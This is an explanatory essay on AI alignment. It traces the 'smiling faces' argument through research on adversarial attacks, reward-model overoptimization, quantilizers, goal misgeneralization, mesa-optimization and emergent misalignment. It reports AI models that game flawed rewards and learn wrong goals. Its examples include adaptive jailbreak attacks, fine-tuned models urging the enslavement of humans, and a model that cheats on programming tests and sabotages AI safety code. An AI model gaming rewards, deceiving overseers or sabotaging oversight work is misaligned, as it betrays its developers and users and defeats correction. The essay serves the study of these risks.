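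Christiano's best guess was that a network must be larger to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most images right. Adversarial training would therefore need more data and a larger network, but would probably work given enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Christiano wasn't claiming that anyone had solved the problem, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of his programme from the same year, lists robustness to adversarial inputs as a broad open question.

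The two were partly talking about different attackers. Christiano's guess is about small changes to natural images, whereas Yudkowsky was thinking of any input that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano could therefore be right about small changes and still be wrong about the wider range of inputs.

Some of the evidence favours Christiano. In 2017, before the exchange, Madry and colleagues attacked a hardened classifier of handwritten digits. They could fool it only with changes large enough to be meaningful, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites later results by Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how resistance to attack grows with network size and the amount of data. Their best network classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images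 correctly, and they predicted that further scaling would slowly raise this to a ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. These results support Christiano's view that size helps, but the researchers considered it impractical to get much closer to the ceiling by scaling alone.

Other results favour Yudkowsky. Computer programs play the board game Go far better than any person, but researchers found simple strategies that beat them. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in 2024, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Go is a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed and the program is superhuman on average.

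Defences for image classifiers have had similar trouble. One leading method, diffusion-based purification, adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to clean it up before classifying it. The cleaning was supposed to make any attacked image more like a natural one. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu proved that an ordinary gradient attack can steer the cleaning process. Earlier tests had used faulty gradients and had judged each attack by a single random cleaning. When Kassis and colleagues fixed the gradients and allowed the attacker several tries, the share of images still classified correctly fell below about 17%. Taking a majority vote over many cleanings helped, but a different kind of attack then brought the figure close to zero.

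The same is true of language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported very low success rates. Surviving a fixed set of attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

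One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* thought the difficulty might lie in the categories themselves. Whether a business plan will make a profit can depend on tiny details, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be jagged at every scale. This doesn't matter for most plans, but it does when someone picks a plan by searching along the boundary. The essay's author replied that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to exist and be learnable. That is true, but a jagged boundary takes much more data to learn. Learning to judge whether a plan would make people happy could take more data than learning to recognize a smile.

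### When the trained system is the attacker

An image classifier is attacked only if somebody decides to attack it, but a reward model is effectively under attack throughout training, because the system being trained changes in whatever way raises the score it receives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and they trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimized the language model's answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold model rated them.

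They expressed the amount of optimization as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, even as the small model's score keeps rising. For the best of *n*, the peak is at d = α/2β, and all the gains are gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exactly right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

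With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve gives these scores:

| Answers examined | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The first hundred answers bring most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow, so this failure is much milder than a galaxy filled with smiley faces. Larger reward models and more training comparisons also raised the peak. But the experiment covers only text from one family of models, and it used one network in place of human judgement. The curve may not keep its shape when a system can do things its original version almost never did.

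A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model diverges from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect as stopping the training early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare.

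Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/t³. One answer in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. A system could leave 99.9% of its behaviour unchanged and give one of these extreme answers the other 0.1% of the time. The divergence is about 0.02, so the penalty is tiny, but the average reward rises by about 15. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would raise the average by only about 0.007, because even the one-in-a-trillion errors are about 7.

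If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get arbitrarily high reward at almost no penalty while doing no better by the true standard than the original model. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of the answers, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the true result. When the researchers searched several open reward models for extreme scores, they found tails that looked light. But Gao and colleagues' curves still turn downwards, which suggests that real errors depend on the kind of answer.

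Work from 2025 has mostly looked for better ways to stop the search. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall in several methods of choosing among sampled answers, and proposed a way to estimate where the peak lies. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that picking the best of *n* goes wrong when *n* is too large, and designed an alternative that doesn't get worse with more samples. Their method limits a different measure of change, the chi-squared divergence. The method that Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed in *Correlated Proxies* also limits this divergence.

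This measure is much harder to cheat. If P is the original behaviour and Q the optimized behaviour, the average error can rise by at most

√(χ²(Q, P) × Var(error)),

where the variance is the one under P. In the example with heavy tails, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.02. A designer who limited it to 1 would keep the average error from rising by more than one standard deviation. The price is that the system also has to forgo excellent answers that the original model would hardly ever have given.

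### How exact does the concept have to be?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a small error in a powerful system's values could destroy nearly everything of value. He wrote that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. In his best-known example, a system that shares every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

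In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace answered with the example of human faces. A face is also complicated, and a picture without a nose would be badly wrong. Someone writing rules for drawing a face might well leave something out. But networks that learn from photographs produce convincing faces, including details such as nostrils, without being given a list of parts. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that language models put English adjectives in the customary order (size before colour, for instance), though their designers never told them to. Perhaps machines can learn what belongs in a good life just as completely.

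Critics replied that these programs produce typical faces, whereas a system pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. A face generator's most typical output is an ordinary face. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can give a very different result. Researchers who have run such searches on image classifiers have tended to get strange, dreamlike patterns. A system that chooses among possible futures by their scores would use its concept of value as the detector, so the quality of a generator's typical faces is weak evidence about what the system would choose.

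Grace's defenders replied that many image programs combine a model of realistic pictures with a detector that steers towards the requested subject. The model keeps the detector from producing nonsense. A planning system could similarly consider only realistic plans and pick those with good results. The critics accepted that this helps with faces, but said that it sacrifices quality for typicality. Many futures that people would consider very good might look strange today, and a system that keeps to familiar plans would never reach them.

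Grace's point succeeds against one form of the fragility argument. In the boredom example, a programmer forgets to include something, and a system that learns from rich enough data is much less likely to have that kind of gap. The faces are weaker evidence about errors that only a search would find. The data also differ, because a face generator learns from many photographs of complete faces, while nobody has examples of the long-term futures that a powerful system might bring about.

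Carlsmith examined the reasoning behind fragility in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest he found to a formal argument was extremal Goodhart, applied to a slightly wrong measure of value. If the measure stops agreeing with true value altogether once the search goes far beyond familiar options, a top score gives no information about true value. The winning option should then be expected to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith didn't consider this conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also noted Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong.

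Carlsmith then applied the argument to people. Human values differ too, and under the argument any difference, however small, could ruin everything. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a simulated life in an experience machine. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, their ideal future would be worthless. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each might fill the universe with something the other considered worthless. People might come to agree if they reflected long enough, but he called this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody had yet defended.

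This could be a reason to distrust everyone, or a sign that the argument proves too much. Carlsmith thought that a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimization, and it would be useful to know which. It also matters whether the optimization has to be extreme.

### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out one way to limit it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer starts from a source of fairly safe actions, such as the actions a person might take. A maximizer would look for the action with the highest score. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the actions, ranked by score and weighted by how often the source produces them. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so for any kind of harm,

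expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the original source.

If the source causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 times, because it makes any answer at most 100 times as likely. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is or how the score goes wrong. It also blocks the trick with heavy-tailed errors, which depends on making a one-in-a-trillion answer a billion times more likely.

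The guarantee gets weaker as the task gets harder. If only one action in a billion would accomplish what the designer wants, *q* has to be about a billionth, and the guarantee no longer rules out a one-in-a-million disaster. The risk also adds up over time. A system that ran a one-in-10,000 risk in each of 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. An action that is harmless when a person takes it occasionally may also be harmful when a machine takes it constantly.

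A conservative classifier limits the concept instead of the search. An ordinary classifier divides all possible inputs between its categories, so it may label large regions with no training examples as "smile". Arbital's article on conservative concepts recommends a fairly simple boundary that includes as little as possible beyond the positive examples. In its example, a machine that has seen some burritos and has to make another should make something well inside the range it has seen, even if many stranger objects might also count as burritos.

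Such a classifier could well reject a molecular smiley face even if nobody had thought of one, since it looks nothing like a photograph of a person. But the classifier needs a measure of likeness, and adversarial examples are inputs for which a network's measure differs from ours. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods meant to detect such inputs. The errors in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment lay on the same spheres as the training data, so a test for unusual distances from the centre would have missed them all. A tight boundary also rejects good things that nobody has yet seen. A machine that recognized only the kinds of happiness in its training photographs would avoid the molecular faces, but it would have no reason to pursue any happiness that looked different.

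## From misclassified smiles to goal misgeneralization

The 2008 argument assumes that the larger machine will pursue whatever its recognizer rewards, but training may not ensure this. Since 2021 researchers have shown that agents can receive a correct reward throughout training and still end up pursuing something else, which they call goal misgeneralization. It closely resembles the smiling-faces problem, but the mistake is in the goal the agent learns rather than in the recognizer.

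### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

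The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But in the training levels, an agent would succeed whether it headed for the coin or just headed right, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Heading right seems to have been easier to learn.

A simple success rate would hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might mistake a skilled player with the wrong goal for a mediocre one.

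Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the 100,000 levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. To use this fix, however, somebody first has to realize that the coin's position matters.

The repair was harder in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This may be because cheese a few squares from the corner is much weaker evidence against "go to the corner" than a coin in the middle of a level is against "go right".

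### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let *R* be the reward used in training. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if, in a changed environment, it earns little of *R* but acts as though it were pursuing some other reward. To make "acts as though" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. If the agent is pursuing a goal, the probability of the path is

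p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ p(τ | G) η(G),

where the sum covers every possible goal *G*, and η(*G*) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The other explanation is that the agent is a "device", a set of fixed reactions with no goal, and a similar sum gives p<sub>device</sub>(τ). Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and p<sub>agent</sub> is higher than p<sub>device</sub> on average.

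The researchers tested this calculation on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's former location came from something pursuing a goal, compared with about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments.

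Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system. It adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further training or prompting would get it to do so. Otherwise, the failure is a lack of ability. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

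Their main example uses an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and received repeated penalties. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map.

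The two tests show the difference between incompetence and a wrong goal. The agent that got stuck did little harm, while the one that followed the bad guide did much worse than an agent moving at random. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misgeneralized goal from a wrong reward by how the system scores on the reward used to train it. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly, while a system with a wrong reward scores well despite behaving badly.

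| Failure | Skill in the new situation | Reward in the new situation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Intact | High | A machine builds molecular smiley faces, and its recognizer returns +1 for each |
| Goal misgeneralization | Intact | Low | An agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Incompetence | Lost | Low | An agent with an upside-down view gets stuck |

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world works. Improving that model should make the system more competent in new situations, but if the system plans towards the wrong goal, this also makes it better at reaching that goal.

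### Where the two arguments agree

Both arguments start from the fact that several rules can fit the same training record. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new settings, and some proxy, such as the right-hand end of the level, must be correlated with the reward in training but not afterwards. They think most realistic tasks meet both conditions. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on its inductive bias, as in premise 3.

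Yudkowsky's reversed tank story also has a counterpart. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

The later work also includes a version of the machine that behaves well while it is weak. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI programmer whose designers want useful code, but which has learned to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its work. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later, the system can hack into banks and bribe people to click. They call the details of the story quite implausible, but it has the same structure as the story of the smiles, with clicks in place of smiles.

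"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) includes a small real example of a system whose own skill changes its circumstances. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was bad at chopping, getting faster always increased its reward. Once it became good, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In another version, where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, it wiped them out permanently. Premise 5 also describes a flaw that is hidden while a system is weak and appears as it becomes more powerful.

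Premise 4, however, has no counterpart in these experiments, because nobody's values affect what counts as a coin or a sphere. Goal misgeneralization can therefore happen even when the intended goal is clear, which makes it a more general problem in one way. But for the same reason, CoinRun provides no evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about categories like happiness.

### Outer and inner alignment

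The two arguments differ in where the error occurs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the usual terms for this. They consider a case in which training produces a network that itself searches for plans and ranks them by an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. There are then two places where things can go wrong:

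- **Outer alignment** is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend.
- **Inner alignment** is the problem of making the network's own objective match the training objective.

Their example of an inner failure is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to reach red things instead, it will walk past a blue door towards a red object. Shah and colleagues use the terms more loosely, without requiring any internal search. For them, outer problems come from incorrect feedback, and inner problems come from feedback that is correct but compatible with several goals.

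By this standard, the molecular smiley faces are mainly an outer failure. In Hibbard's 2001 design, the recognizer's output is the training objective for the larger machine, and the recognizer gives the faces a high score. The scenario also assumes there is no inner failure, because only a machine that pursued the recognizer's +1s would fill a galaxy with the faces. If the larger machine had misgeneralized, it might have learned to tell jokes because jokes made people smile in training, and kept telling them when nobody was there to smile.

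But the recognizer was also trained, and it learned the wrong rule from correct labels. So something very like goal misgeneralization happens in the first step of Hibbard's scheme, and the second step then uses the faulty recognizer as its reward. Whether the first step counts as goal misgeneralization depends partly on the definition. A classifier that only sorts photographs doesn't pursue a goal, and Langosco and colleagues remark that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning.

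Hibbard's scheme could suffer both failures at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the AI may then also generalize badly from it. Another CoinRun test suggests how this might look. The agent has two learned parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had been seeking the critic's highest estimates.

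The two parts had trained together on one correct reward but had learned different wrong goals. Even a perfect recognizer might therefore not have saved Hibbard's proposal, because the part of the machine that acts could still have learned to pursue something else. This objection does not depend on what Yudkowsky said about smiles.

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 how correct examples can teach an AI the wrong rule, and why the error might stay hidden until the system became powerful. In that sense, his smiling-faces argument prefigures goal misgeneralization. But it doesn't include the main finding of the later work, that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of that idea back to at least 2016. One of the two sources they cite is an article by Yudkowsky on "optimization daemons", so he had reached the idea by then.

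### Ice cream and evolution

Public debate about goal misgeneralization has mostly been about evolution, the main analogy in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an observer could hardly have predicted the taste for ice cream, and that the preferences of a powerful AI will be just as hard to predict from its training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book as calling these preferences "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, whatever the training method.

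Hubinger and colleagues had used the same analogy, with evolution as the training process and the human brain as the mesa-optimizer. They warned that it would not hold up under intense scrutiny, but offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can occur.

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope gave it that scrutiny. He argued that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and that each person then acquired values by learning. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected for circuits that made people value it. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that will make the decisions, and an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

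Pope thought people's liking for ice cream had an ordinary explanation. Ice cream activates innate circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt, so people who try it want more. His lesson for AI was that developers shouldn't reward bad actions. He added that this isn't easy, because modern systems often learn from reward models whose exact behaviour their makers don't know.

Pope's account makes the ice cream story resemble Hibbard's machine much more than CoinRun. The reward circuits evolved before ice cream existed, and they respond to it more strongly than to the foods they evolved for. Ice cream triggers those circuits as a molecular smiley face would trigger a fixed smile recognizer. Pope's explanation therefore weakens the ice cream analogy as evidence about gradient descent but supports the 2008 argument against any machine with a hard-wired reward.

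His remedy doesn't cover CoinRun either. Nobody rewarded those agents for skipping the coin, because in training the coin was always where they were heading. Withholding reward from bad actions helps only if training includes situations where the good and bad goals lead to different actions.

Barnett and colleagues make an objection similar to Pope's. The genome holds very little information compared with a brain, so evolution controls behaviour only coarsely, while gradient descent can adjust every weight. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for".

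This is a good argument about precision, and it explains why developers can closely shape a language model's ordinary behaviour. But gradient descent could also adjust every weight of the CoinRun agent. Fine control over the weights lets a trainer get exactly the behaviour she checks for, but it doesn't determine what happens in other situations. Similarly, the child's upbringing predicts her opinion of loans well, but it predicts less well what she would think of a financial arrangement new to her culture.

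Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison because breeders choose deliberately. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least across the range of behaviour we see now, and that careful breeding might keep working until far beyond present human abilities. A MIRI staff member answered that breeders wanted pugs and bulldogs but also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and that AI systems start out much less constrained than dogs. The breathing problems show that selection has unwanted side effects, but pugs are still friendly, so the example does little to show that selecting for friendliness would produce a creature that only appeared friendly.

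The evolution analogy shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. Neither the analogy nor the experiments provide much evidence about how often gradient descent does this, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's evidence that current systems have alien drives. One of the book's examples is the chatbot Grok, which made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". They reply that this bad behaviour is thoroughly human. A commenter on their essay thought this was beside the point, because a human with superhuman powers could be a disaster too.

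### What language models learn from narrow training

Recent experiments have produced more behaviour of this human kind from training data that contains no mention of it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

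It also changed in ways unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. They asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure rose to about 50%.

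In their control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. So the code alone can't be the cause. The researchers suggest that the model responds to the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. An assistant looks malicious when it slips security holes into a stranger's program, but helpful when it supplies them for a lesson.

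In terms of the 2008 argument, the insecure examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people". The designer might intend only the narrow rule, but the model partly learns the broad one. Adding a request for insecure code makes the broad rule fit the examples much worse, so it works like putting the coins in random places.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. This seems right under the formal definitions of goal misgeneralization, which require behaviour that fits some other goal. Premises 1 to 3 still describe emergent misalignment, because they are about rules that fit examples and don't require a goal.

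The examples don't have to look harmful. The same researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued lists of numbers, then removed that instruction and trained another copy on the lists. The new copy also gave misaligned answers, particularly when a question's format resembled that of the training examples. These lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can spread even without such numbers. In that experiment, a model trained on insecure code generated the lists, and the researchers removed every list containing any of 34 suspect numbers, leaving data in which a reader would find nothing wrong.

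In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a faulty reward can have similar effects. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, which the faulty reward encouraged, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the cheating implied about the model's role.

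In this case, an outer failure leads to a further failure of generalization. This suggests that one can't judge how serious a flawed reward is just from the actions it directly encourages.

Other groups have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. It appears to be fairly easy to prevent or reduce. According to Betley and colleagues, one group found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and that a small amount of later training on harmless examples reduced it considerably. The group also found a pattern of internal activity that it called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active in conversations unrelated to code.

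*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether such training damages what a model has already learned about honesty. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty, and shifted the retrained model's activity in that direction. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's. Because the direction still worked after the bad training, the model had apparently kept its representation of honesty, but that representation had less influence on its answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so making the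 model more honest removed at most about half of them.

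## What language models' grasp of human concepts shows

The language model that learned to give bad financial advice kept a usable representation of honesty, even though its answers became less honest. So a concept can be present in a system without controlling what the system does. Judging the 2008 argument against today's language models therefore means asking three things:

1. Does the system represent the intended concept?
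2. Can developers make its behaviour depend on that concept?
3. Does its behaviour still depend on the concept when something searches hard for high-scoring options?

Suppose someone asks a machine to make people happy. The machine represents the concept of a happy person if it can tell that a molecular smiley face isn't one. Its behaviour depends on the concept if it doesn't build such faces because it can tell the difference. The dependence holds under hard search if the machine still builds nothing like them after comparing billions of possible plans.

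### A judge that anyone can question

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year Matthew Barnett, who went on to criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. Others had argued more crudely that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values and that GPT-4 had proved MIRI wrong. Barnett thought this misrepresented MIRI and asked readers not to draw that conclusion from his essay.

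Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of pointing out to a machine which outcomes are good and which are bad. An AI could understand human values perfectly and be no help with this, because it might lie about them or say nothing. The designer needs a function she can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one, since anyone could ask it an ethical question and usually get a reasonable answer. He expected that a model that also handled images could soon serve developers as a "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person. In principle, they could then connect it to a machine that maximizes the function's output.

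Barnett quoted a 2016 paper by Nate Soares to show that MIRI had thought this part hard. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

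Barnett argued that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* didn't require a superintelligence to have a better guide than the average person. In that essay, Yudkowsky wrote about capturing all the judgements that the wisher himself would make, which are already in the wisher's head. Barnett concluded that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had solved the alignment problem.

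His proposal is close to Hibbard's 2001 design, in which a trained judge supplies the values for a more capable machine. But the new judge, GPT-4, is far better because it learned from a huge amount of text, including arguments about what happiness is. Hibbard was right at least that machines would learn to tell a smiley face from a person long before they could control a galaxy.

### Two meanings of "human values"

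One participant in the discussion noticed that the two sides were using "human values" differently. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. GPT-4 can give such answers, and so can almost anyone. Yudkowsky meant something like what people would value if they knew more, thought for longer and argued through the hard cases. He calls his version of this coherent extrapolated volition. Working it out might require new moral ideas, which the participant thought would be about as hard to produce as original science and far beyond GPT-4.

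*Magical Categories* uses the more demanding meaning, since only moral argument can settle its borderline cases. Barnett accepted this reading of the essay but pointed out that Yudkowsky also advised first building a more limited machine that does a particular job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. That machine needs little more than ordinary judgements, and Yudkowsky had described even explaining the job to it as difficult.

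Soares also argued that GPT-4's answers didn't address the main difficulty. In his view, that had always been finding concepts that are safe to optimize very hard, not getting a machine to see that someone should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does would not identify those concepts. Barnett asked him to name something in this area that people could do and future models couldn't. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect the next models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, which tells a machine how to find out what people would want instead of giving it a list.

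Soares also narrowed the disagreement by conceding that he didn't think the learning problem was "all that hard" if designers may define the goal indirectly, by pointing the machine at people and having it work out what they would want. The difficulty is in pointing it at the right thing. Small flaws in a language model's picture of how people reflect could lead to very different conclusions, so he would rather point a superintelligence at a careful human than at a model's imitation of one.

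The molecular smiley face doesn't require the demanding meaning, because almost everyone rejects it at once. There is now very good evidence that language models represent the intended concept in cases like this, including the small model whose moral ratings closely matched people's. Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside current systems often find representations that people can recognize, though he warns that serious selection effects bias this evidence. For cases that people haven't thought through, nobody has shown that a model has the right concept, and it isn't clear what the right answers would be.

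### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person will give a thumbs-up. He said that getting human values into an AI's predictions is fairly straightforward, but getting them into its preferences is very hard, and that his essays were always about the preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because a difficult and unreliable process has to handle something complicated. He compared GPT-4 to a better ball bearing for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need ball bearings but was never impossible for lack of them.

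He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, so its older writing didn't guard against this misunderstanding. Soares found some support in the abstract of his own paper, which says that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett objected that he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Another participant said that everyone agreed about what a superintelligence would understand and the dispute was about earlier systems. This seems right, and the timing matters because Bensinger's argument that the genie knows but doesn't care assumed that programmers have to write the goal before the machine understands people. If a machine understands people while it is still weak, its developers can use that understanding when they shape its goals.

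Someone summarized Barnett's point as being that the message specifying human values can now be very short, because code can call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted the summary. Bensinger replied that it takes just as little code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks phoning a stranger, or even a moral philosopher, solves much of the alignment problem.

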